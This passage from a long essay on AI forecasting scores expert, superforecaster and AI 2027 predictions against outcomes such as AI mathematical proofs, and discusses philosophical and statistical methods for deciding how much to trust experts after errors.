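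The participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models met the conditions for a higher rating in all three cases. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions about one company are weak evidence.

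One forecast from the same period predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the scenario they had helped to write. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had the best AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were assessing their own work, and other ways of averaging the results put progress closer to the scenario's pace, but all of their averages show slower progress than the scenario predicted.

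### Two Millennium Prize Problems

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The experts answer new questions about AI every month, as do a group of superforecasters and members of the public.

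One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven mathematical problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by 2027, about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost identical to the experts'.

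AI exceeded expectations twice in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an unreleased AI system, that the equations describing how fluids move can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company had set the system to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems a week earlier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI.

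On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It runs to 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof's correctness in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

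Judged by these events, the median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 has a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3, the same as Fermi's 10%. The 20% forecast for 2030 scores about 0.63 and 1.6. But the panel will record a different result, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Institute requires publication, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

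The answer for 2027 will therefore be no, and the experts' 10% forecast will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01 even though the event had, in substance, already happened. Even the answer for 2030 is uncertain, because the institute took seven years after publication to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier.

Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2027 only a 2% chance. He wondered whether the rule also explained why other people's forecasts for 2030 were so low. The 10% for 2027 suggests it did not, because anyone applying the rule would have given a figure close to zero. The typical expert was probably considering simply when AI would solve a problem, and gave too low a chance.

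Mayland himself gave 40% for 2030, twice the median. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark early in 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was right to within a few months, although a rival solved it first. This is one correct forecast by someone with an interest in optimism, so it is weak evidence about enthusiasts in general.

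The experts also disagreed so much that it would be misleading to say they were all wrong. A quarter of them gave at least an even chance of success by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. A reader who takes the median as the experts' view and discounts them all would also discount the people who were closest to being right.

Forecasters on Metaculus fared no better than the panel. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median date was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and to qualify, an AI system had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the result. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as late as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. He cautions that many people don't update their forecasts, so the real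 expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

Some experts had already stopped trusting such dates. The evening before the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at a dinner where someone asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was still several years off. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved a weaker version. His answer was wiser than giving a date, but it is hard to score for accuracy.

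### Revisions in 2026

The panel also predicted too little progress in its other forecasts with early results. In a survey at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so a few lucky successes could have made a large difference.

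Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. METR, a group that tests AI systems, tracks the longest software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The panel forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

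These early results can only make the experts look too cautious. If AI reaches in 2026 the level they forecast for 2030, we know immediately that the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until 2030. The contests that ended on fixed dates don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of whether forecasters tend to guess too low or too high.

Experts and superforecasters have, on average, raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), 264 of them repeated a forecast they had made about nine months earlier. They forecast where AI's effect by 2040 would fall on a ten-point scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.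 The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

These changes are modest. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point. The median expert still expected AI that can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work to arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. All of these answers were given before the autumn's mathematical results.

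The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more sharply, and in both directions. After the slow start of 2025, its members' dates were later than those in *AI 2027*. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed.

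Three months later, the group made its largest revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this revision, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given only an even chance of it arriving before 2029.

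If we accept the factor of 1.7, their 4% has a log score of at least 3.2, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad. But that factor is an estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and if the true figure were 1.3, the model would not have been far off. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their calculations might contain mistakes.

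The AI Futures Project's record shows that a forecaster can predict progress that is too fast one year and too slow the next. People who use evidence well should not be able to guess which way they will revise their forecasts, because if they could, they would have revised them already. By that test, the project's changes of direction look better than a long series of small revisions in the same direction. The panel has made only one such comparison, so it's too early to say which pattern it follows.

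### Money and adoption

Forecasts of how much people use AI and how much they pay for it have been too high in some cases and too low in others. The largest recent miss was on revenue. Many participants in the 2025 survey expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Epoch AI considered whether participants had misunderstood the question or relied on an outdated starting figure, but neither would explain the whole gap. *AI 2027* came much closer, forecasting a yearly revenue rate of $18 billion for OpenAI, when the actual rate reached about $20 billion.

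Other forecasts of AI's effects were too high. *AI 2027* forecast that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, a value OpenAI did not reach until October. Participants in the 2025 survey expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did. People in the Metaculus contest also overestimated computing and publications, but not benchmark scores.

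Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on such questions because they have less data. They can predict a benchmark score by extending a curve of earlier scores, but they have no comparable curve for public concern. Adoption also depends on things that AI researchers don't study. Mayland compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to build products, cities have to permit them one by one, and people have to start using them.

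Driverless taxis provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland forecast their share by assuming it would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, more than three times as much. If Mayland's forecast is closer, the experts who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics will have overestimated how quickly driverless taxis would spread.

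Most of the panel's forecasts about everyday use have not reached their deadlines. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, compared with about 4% in late 2024. Until such forecasts can be checked, nobody can say that experts underestimate AI's economic effects. The revenue figures alone don't justify raising all of these forecasts.

### How often experts err, and in which direction

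This record gives some support to the claim that experts are often wrong when they deny that something is coming soon. The 2022 survey is the most direct measurement. Leaving out the three milestones that had already happened, at least five of the other 29 arrived within about a year, even though the researchers had given this less than a 10% chance. Such denials therefore failed at least 17% of the time, about twice as often as the researchers' own probabilities allowed. Still, most of the milestones they thought distant had not arrived by then. Across all subjects in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, predicting no change did better than the typical participant, which would be impossible if unlikely-sounding events usually happened.

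There is stronger evidence that forecasts about AI tend to be too low, but only for what AI can do on tests and in mathematics. Forecasts were too low on both benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, on all four AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and on the benchmarks in the Metaculus contest as a group. The panel's early results also fit this pattern, but they were very unlikely to show anything else.

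Correlation between the questions weakens this evidence. If unbiased forecasters are too low half the time and biased ones 90% of the time, six independent forecasts that were all too low would favour bias by a likelihood ratio of 34. But MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and all six misses from these contests may reflect only two developments: the improvement of language models in 2021 and 2022, and the arrival of systems that could reason through hard mathematics. In that case, the ratio is only about 3.

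A reader who initially thought bias and no bias equally likely would then be about 76% sure of bias, which is enough to lean towards earlier dates than those forecast for feats of this kind. The size of the adjustment depends on whose forecast it is. The superforecasters of 2022 needed a much larger correction than the experts, the participants in the 2025 survey needed hardly any, and *AI 2027* needed a correction towards later dates.

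People can also overcorrect. In the week after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, bettors on a prediction market raised the estimated chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the new figure an overreaction.

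## How much weight an expert keeps after an error

Suppose a reader has confirmed that a forecast was real and wrong, and knows how the same people did on other questions, as with the superforecasters' miss on the Mathematical Olympiad. The reader still has to decide how much to believe them next time, and whom to believe instead.

### A novice and two experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, posed the problem that much later work starts from. A novice hears two experts disagree and knows too little about the subject to judge which of them is right. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to trust one more than the other, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

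1. The arguments that the experts give, and how well they answer each other.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Other experts' opinions of their competence, including their qualifications.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

The experts' arguments help a novice less than we might hope, because the novice usually can't check the premises. A novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some sign that the first has greater expertise. But quick, fluent answers may only show that an expert is practiced at debating.

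Another expert's agreement strengthens the evidence for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose one expert's support for a claim has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a colleague would agree with that expert 80% of the time whether or not the claim was true, the colleague's support adds nothing and the ratio stays at 3. If the colleague would agree 80% of the time when the claim was true and 40% of the time when it was false, the ratio doubles to 6. A few independent experts can therefore provide stronger evidence than a large group that follows one leader.

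Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap like that justifies discounting the judgment of an expert with such an interest somewhat, even before the expert has made a mistake.

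Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who knows too little to judge experts' current answers may seem unable to judge their past ones. He answers that a question that is beyond a novice now can become easy later. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see the answer. Forecasts about AI can become easy to check in the same way. In 2022 it took some expertise to say anything useful about whether AI would reach a gold-medal score by 2025, and now anyone can look it up.

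A reliable tool can also make an answer checkable. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice*, imagines a novice watching two mathematicians solve a problem she can't solve. Their record is useless to her unless she has a computer to check their answers.

Goldman adds that many expert successes are too specific to be luck. A doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands probably didn't guess. Most forecasts about AI are yes-or-no predictions or dates within a few decades. These are easier to get right by chance, so an expert needs more correct forecasts to show skill.

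Goldman admits that novices seldom have such records. A juror can't leave the court to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Goldman suggests that novices who trust experts with proven records can extend that trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

Worsnip's *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the philosophical debate, contrasts two definitions of an expert. The first covers people with official standing, who are easy to find but may be unreliable, and the second covers people who are usually right, who deserve trust but are hard to find. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with standing as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable. A single famous mistake is rarely a strong reason, because even a very reliable expert who makes hundreds of forecasts will get some of them badly wrong.

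### Adopting the expert's probability

The simplest way to defer is to adopt the expert's probability. If the expert says there is a 10% chance that AI will do something this year, the reader believes 10% too. Philosophers call this rule Reflection and write it as

P(claim is true | expert's probability is x) = x

where P is the reader's own probability and the vertical bar means "given that".

Some philosophers go further and hold that laypeople should set their own judgement aside entirely wherever they can identify experts. As Worsnip explains, they argue that a perfect reasoner might do best by giving their own view a little weight, but real people tend to give theirs too much. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that we would then have to believe an expert who said something obviously absurd. Worsnip thinks her objection works better against one expert than against a broad consensus,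 since scientific truths can sound absurd.

Reflection has a deeper problem, which *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains with a small mathematical example. In a version adapted to forecasters, a reader wants to defer to whichever of Ann and Ben is the better judge of AI but doesn't know which one that is. Ann is 70% sure that she is the better judge, and Ben is 60% sure that he is. The reader then learns that it is Ann. Under Reflection, the reader should adopt all of Ann's opinions, including her 70% confidence that she is the better judge. But the reader should now be 100% sure that she is.

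The rule therefore fails for any expert who doubts their own reliability, which includes most experts worth listening to, particularly after a serious error.

An obvious fix is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning what the reader has learned. If Ann were told that she is the better judge, she would also be 100% sure of it, so the conflict disappears. This is also a sensible way to use old forecasts. If experts answered before AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a reader who defers to them should estimate what they would say now.

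On its own, though, the repaired rule is too weak to rule out deferring to an anti-expert. Suppose Ann and Ben are each 80% sure that the other is the better judge. Whichever of them is better would change their mind on being told, so the reader can follow the repaired rule perfectly. Yet the better judge is an anti-expert on who is better, because that person always leans the wrong way. A reader who let the better judge place even-money bets on this question would lose every time, while a reader who picked a name at random would break even on average.

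### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a test that avoids both problems. We defer to an expert, in their sense, if we would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than using our own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust:

E(X | expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

Here X is any quantity, t is any number, and E is the reader's own estimate. If the reader learns only that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the reader's estimate must also become at least t. The same holds for "at most". The two estimates don't have to be equal.

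Ann and Ben would pass this test if Ann were 90% sure she was the better judge whenever that was true, and Ben were 80% sure he was whenever that was true. A reader who gave each of them a 50% chance of being the better judge would then know that the better judge, whoever it was, was closer to the truth than the reader, though both forecasters could still have doubts about themselves.

Total trust can also be limited to one subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Within a single subject, an expert can earn total trust even if they are somewhat miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster has answered 120 questions about whether AI would pass various tests within a year.

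| Forecaster's probability | Questions | AI passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 75% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 25% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

This forecaster is overconfident, since events they call 75% likely happen 70% of the time and those they call 25% likely happen 30% of the time. They also considered the wrong outcome more likely on 30 of the 120 questions, and any of those mistakes could have become famous.

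Now suppose a reader who can't tell the questions apart gives AI a 50% chance on each. A ticket for each question costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if AI passes. Relying on their own 50%, the reader would buy no tickets and gain nothing. The forecaster would buy 60 tickets for $43.20 and collect $45, a gain of $1.80. The reader does better by letting the forecaster decide, and would do at least as well that way at any other ticket price.

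A reader who knows the forecaster's record can do even better by treating "75%" as 70%. That reader would buy only the ten tickets the forecaster was certain about, and gain $2.80. So the forecaster's opinions are better than the reader's own, and correcting them improves them further.

If AI had passed only 30 of the 50 tests that the forecaster gave it a 75% chance of passing, the forecaster's 60 tickets would have returned $40, for a net loss of $3.20. The reader should then stop letting the forecaster decide, but could still use the forecasts by treating "75%" as 60% rather than 50%.

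Dorst and colleagues also prove that we totally trust an expert's estimate of something if and only if we expect it to be more accurate than our own on every reasonable measure, leaving aside cases where we are sure the two estimates are the same. Expecting a better Brier score alone is not enough. In the first section, for example, the bold forecaster had the better Brier score, but the cautious one had the better log score. Their results on those five questions give neither forecaster a reason to let the other make every decision.

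After an expert makes an error, we should ask whether we would still decide better with the expert's opinions than with our own. Most people probably would, since a typical member of the public would have finished near the bottom of the tournament in which the superforecasters missed the Olympiad result. Worsnip reports a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who says that if experts disagree about a question, it must be hard, and a layperson is even less likely to settle it. Huemer concludes that laypeople should then suspend judgement instead of going back to their own opinion.

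### Four responses to an error

A reader who hears an expert give AI a 10% chance, and knows the expert has been wrong before, can respond in one of four ways.

| Response | What the reader does with the 10% | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the number | Reads it as, say, 25% | Many scored forecasts with a steady gap between what the expert says and what happens |
| Defer partly | Averages it with another forecast | Scores for both forecasters, or doubt about which is better |
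| Ignore the expert | Keeps the probability they had before | Signs that the expert would say 10% whatever was coming, or is repeating someone the reader has already counted |
| Treat them as an anti-expert | Raises their own probability | A fair sample in which the expert was more likely to deny events that happened than events that did not |

The doctors who overestimated pneumonia are the best case for correcting an expert's estimates, because their record was long enough for a reader to work out that when they said 90%, the actual chance was about 15%. A reader can't tell from one error whether the expert usually estimates too high, usually estimates too low or was simply unlucky.

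Adjusting an expert's forecast for a past error also assumes that the expert hasn't changed. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's forecast of AI's mathematics score was far too low. A year later, having seen his mistake, he made a good forecast. Anyone who had raised the new forecast to make up for the old error would have corrected for that error a second time.

Partial deference suits a reader who isn't sure that the expert is better than the alternative. Suppose the expert puts the chance of some AI development at 10%, and the reader would put it at 50% without the expert but is 80% sure that the expert knows much more about the question. A simple compromise is to weight the two estimates by that confidence, which gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%. If another error cut the reader's confidence in the expert from 80% to 60%, the answer would rise to 26%, and the expert's estimate would still count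 for more than the reader's own.

Ignoring an expert is justified only by evidence that their statements carry no information. Alexander's futurist can be ignored, even though he is usually right, because he says that nothing will change whatever the news. So can an expert who, in Goldman's terms, only reflects another expert's opinion. But an expert should not be ignored for even a very embarrassing forecast if the events they give high probabilities happen more often than those they give low ones.

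Showing that someone is an anti-expert is much harder. Being wrong most of the time isn't enough. When the doctors gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, the patient usually didn't have it, but those patients were still more likely to have it than patients the doctors rated lower. Treating "90%" as a sign of health would therefore have been a mistake. A run of errors can also be luck. If 100 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about three will get all five wrong. Someone who searches for the worst record will find those three and may conclude that the opposite of what they say is usually true.

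### A formula for sharing out the weight

Machine learning researchers have studied partial deference under the name "prediction with expert advice". Herrmann argues that their methods partly solve Goldman's problem, because the novice no longer has to choose one expert. Before each question is settled, every expert makes a forecast and the novice takes a weighted average. Afterwards each expert receives a loss, a penalty for inaccuracy such as a Brier or log score, and the novice recalculates the weights.

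One standard version is the exponentially weighted average forecaster. With two experts, its forecast is

(w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where wᵢ = e^(−η × Lᵢ)

Here fᵢ is expert i's current forecast, Lᵢ is that expert's total loss so far, and e is about 2.718. The learning rate η (the Greek letter eta) controls how quickly errors reduce an expert's weight. At a rate of zero, the experts' weights stay equal. With more experts, the sums have more terms.

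With M experts, T questions and a suitable learning rate, the method guarantees that the novice's average loss will exceed the best expert's by at most an amount proportional to √(ln M / T). Quadrupling the number of questions therefore halves this maximum gap. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the novice do badly. It requires a loss that has an upper limit and is convex, which means that the loss from an average of two forecasts is never greater than the average of their losses. The Brier score meets both conditions.

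The log score has no upper limit, but at a learning rate of 1, the novice's total loss never exceeds the best expert's by more than ln M, which is 0.69 for two experts, however many questions there are. At that rate, each expert's weight is proportional to the probability the expert gave to all the outcomes so far, as in Bayes' rule.

These guarantees are only relative to the best expert available, so if all the experts are poor, the average may be poor too. Herrmann also says that the novice has to know every expert's forecast in advance and learn every outcome, although there are weaker guarantees for novices who miss some outcomes. Herrmann adds that the method fits best when the novice's own decisions don't affect what happens. A city can use it to prepare for hurricanes, but a government that forecasts house prices may change them by acting on the forecast. Forecasts of when AI will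 reach a certain level have the same problem, because governments that believe them may slow AI down.

### One update

We can apply the formula to the Olympiad question from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Suppose a reader starts by giving the superforecasters and the domain experts equal weight. The reader averages the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% to get a forecast of about 5.5%. Then AI reaches the gold-medal score.

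With the log score and a learning rate of 1, the losses are −ln 0.023 = 3.77 for the superforecasters and −ln 0.086 = 2.45 for the experts. The formula turns these losses back into weights of 0.023 and 0.086. Dividing each by their sum of 0.109 gives the superforecasters 21% of the weight and the experts 79%.

Under the Brier score, the superforecasters' loss is 0.977² = 0.955 and the experts' is 0.914² = 0.835. At a learning rate of 2, their weights are e^(−1.909) = 0.148 and e^(−1.671) = 0.188, which normalize to 44% for the superforecasters and 56% for the experts.

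Suppose that on the next question the superforecasters say 10% and the experts say 30%. A reader who weighted them equally would say 20%. After the Olympiad, the reader would say 21% using the Brier weights and 26% using the log weights. How much influence the superforecasters lose for the same mistake therefore depends on how severely the reader penalises confident errors, and neither choice is simply wrong. Herrmann advises policy makers to choose a loss that fits their goals, and doubts that small differences matter much in practice.

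The experts gained weight only because their forecast, though bad, was less wrong than the superforecasters'. If a third forecaster had said 50%, they would now have 82% of the log weight, the experts 14% and the superforecasters 4%. Many people probably feel that they would have said 50%, but given Fischhoff's findings on hindsight, they should claim that weight only if they wrote the forecast down beforehand.

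All four AI questions in that tournament went against the superforecasters. Weighting by the log score on all four would leave them with less than 2% of the weight, which is too harsh if the four results were not independent. A cautious reader could use a learning rate of a quarter, which in effect counts the four questions as one and leaves the superforecasters with about 26%.

### Entering only the famous misses

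The formula is fair only if the reader puts a fair list of questions into it. Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast each forecast whether AI will make 120 different surprising breakthroughs within a year. The sceptic gives each one a 2.3% chance and the enthusiast gives each one 8.6%. Three of the breakthroughs happen and become famous, while everyone forgets the 117 that did not.

| Questions entered | Sceptic and enthusiast: log score, rate 1 | Sceptic and enthusiast: Brier score, rate 2 |
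|---|---|---|
| One famous breakthrough | 21% and 79% | 44% and 56% |
| All three famous breakthroughs | 2% and 98% | 33% and 67% |
| All 120 questions | 98% and 2% | 71% and 29% |

A reader who counts only the three breakthroughs will give the sceptic almost no weight, but counting all 120 questions would leave the enthusiast with almost none, because breakthroughs happened 2.5% of the time, very close to the sceptic's 2.3%. If the reader who counts only breakthroughs collects more famous cases, they will become more confident but no more accurate.

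If breakthroughs were more common, the enthusiast would do better. With one in every 20 questions, the two forecasters would be almost level, and with one in ten the enthusiast would be clearly ahead. We can't estimate how common breakthroughs are from three famous cases. This is the selection problem again, and the formula can't correct for the cases the reader left out. The selection also favours the enthusiast only by accident. On a list of breakthroughs that enthusiasts promised and never delivered, the sceptic would win on every entry.

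### When experts follow the best records

Even complete and perfectly accurate track records can mislead a community if its members use them too soon. Huang's *Track Records* shows this with a computer simulation in which imaginary scientists try to work out how often a coin lands heads. The possible answers are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their opinion. These revisions contain random errors, some much larger than others.

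Each scientist also gives some weight to the average opinion of the colleagues with the best track records. The scientists differ in how much weight they give it and in how many colleagues they consult, from the top 5% to the top half. A track record is the average Brier score of a scientist's past predictions about the tosses, and everyone can see everyone else's. Huang ran this simulation 600 times and compared it with a version in which the scientists ranked one another the same way but formed their opinions only from their own tosses.

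Listening to the colleagues with the best records made the scientists less accurate on average. It also greatly weakened the link between a scientist's recognition and the accuracy of their beliefs, so an outsider would have had less reason to simply trust the most respected scientists.

Huang traces this to early luck combined with a loss of diversity. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and one scientist is sure that it always lands heads. There is a 22% chance that this scientist's first three tosses will all be heads, giving them a perfect record. Others then move towards the lucky scientist's opinion, and the records stop being much use because everyone is making nearly the same predictions. If the coin instead lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who believes 72% will have an average Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who believes 70%, and it would take a huge number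 of tosses to notice the difference.

Huang tried two remedies. When the scientists waited until they had seen 50 tosses before listening to anyone, their accuracy improved greatly once they began listening. When half of them chose their advisers at random, accuracy improved only a little, because they sometimes listened to colleagues with poor judgement. Both remedies are difficult in practice, because waiting takes a long time when evidence comes slowly, and no scientist wants to be the one who consults people with bad records.

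The number 50 applies to Huang's coin, not to AI, but AI forecasters have little evidence to work with. Even in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, only four questions about AI had been resolved after three years. A forecaster who did well on those four may have been skilled or lucky. If other experts now copy that forecaster, their agreement will look like new evidence when it isn't, and the people who might have exposed a mistake will have changed their minds.

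Huang's result doesn't contradict Herrmann's guarantee. Herrmann's novice only listens to the experts, so weighting them by their records doesn't change what they believe, and the novice aims only to do nearly as well as the best of them. Huang's scientists advise one another, so weighting can change what they believe. Her result also isn't inevitable. She discusses a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman in which scientists learn slowly whom to consult, and the most reliable people end up guiding the rest. She writes that it sometimes helps to keep taking seriously people whose first predictions failed.

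### Whether novices can judge experts at all

The philosopher Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that Goldman's whole list asks too much of novices. He agrees that these are the right kinds of evidence and that people use them, but he objects that applying them in a serious dispute takes expertise.

Other experts' agreement counts only if they are independent enough. But scientists have to rely on one another all the time, and only someone who knows the field can say when they do so too much. Qualifications don't settle much either, because long-running disputes have highly qualified people on both sides. In AI, for example, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about the danger.

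Levy thinks track records are no more useful to novices. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Experts still dispute whether Covid lockdowns did more good than harm, and even how recessions affect death rates, so a novice has little chance of judging who predicted these effects accurately. Levy argues that a clear record usually ends the dispute, so the records that could help novices mostly concern questions that experts have already settled.

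He concludes that people use Goldman's evidence to extend trust they already have. Whether someone trusts professors, for example, depends on whether they trust the universities that appoint them. Checking more carefully won't help people who already trust the wrong sources.

Levy is right about much of the argument over AI. A novice can't easily tell whether AI researchers are independent of one another, whether a company's funding has biased a study, or whether a benchmark measures anything important. Choosing a reference class also takes judgement, since different choices gave the same researcher's forecast a 10% or a 25% chance. Even a simple score can depend on a disputed decision. The Clay Institute's rules will give the experts' Millennium Prize forecast for 2027 an excellent score, and a novice who sees only that score will trust the experts more than they deserve on that question.

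Levy's argument is weaker for specific forecasts with near dates. Nobody needs to understand how a language model works to learn that one reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, and people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI accept that it did. Levy remarks that he can easily see when ChatGPT is working and when it has broken down, though he has little hope of understanding how it works. Although such facts soon stop being controversial, we can still learn something about forecasters from how they answered settled questions, and they go on to make forecasts about open ones. Levy's remark that we would already have used a helpful record also fits AI badly, because most of the scored forecasts are only a few years old and few people have looked at them.

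Readers still have to trust, in Levy's sense, whoever collected and scored the forecasts. But they need little trust when the organisers published the questions before anyone knew the answers and included forecasters from both sides, because an organiser who wanted to make the sceptics look good would have had to know in advance which questions they would get right.

Levy proposes improving the signals people rely on, so that reliable sources become easier to recognise. He compares this to the rules and trade associations that let people buy food from strangers once towns had grown too large for personal reputation to protect buyers. Public forecasting records could be one such signal. Herrmann wants experts to register their predictions on a shared platform, and cites sites like Metaculus as proof that this can work. Most of the AI experts whom newspapers quote have no such record, so readers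 have little besides the anecdotes to judge them by.

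## Carrying a record on capabilities over to claims about risk

In the last section, we shifted weight between experts based only on forecasts of what AI can do. People who quote experts on AI often want to know how dangerous it is, and estimates of danger are much harder to score. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk. Whether people who underestimated AI's abilities should also get less weight on its dangers depends on why they were wrong.

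### The dispute over superforecasters

In 2026 Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote that superforecasters' views on AI risk should be "basically no update" for anyone else. He listed four main reasons to defer to people on a subject: they have a good record on that exact subject, they come from a field like mathematics that selects strongly for being right, they regularly make arguments that turn out to be correct, or they are honest and much smarter than you.

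Larsen thinks superforecasters fail on all four. They had badly underestimated benchmark scores, and success in forecasting contests is a weaker filter than becoming a mathematician. Those he had met seemed sensible but knew little about AI, and they reasoned from the fact that new technologies have not wiped people out before. Larsen thinks this is the wrong base rate because AI is more like a new species than a new technology. A former Metaculus employee agreed, having often found that professional forecasters barely knew the arguments for AI being dangerous and did not want to discuss them.

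One commenter defended the superforecasters, arguing that judging AI risk takes knowledge of regulation, of how technologies spread and of the technology itself, and that nobody has a proven record on all three. The commenter accepted that the poor benchmark forecasts should move readers towards people who had done better, including Larsen, but wanted someone to calculate by how much. The commenter also thought Larsen's case was somewhat circular, since he was using his own views about AI to dismiss other people's. Larsen replied that judging someone's arguments for yourself is a proper way to decide whether to defer to them, but this only helps readers who can assess the arguments.

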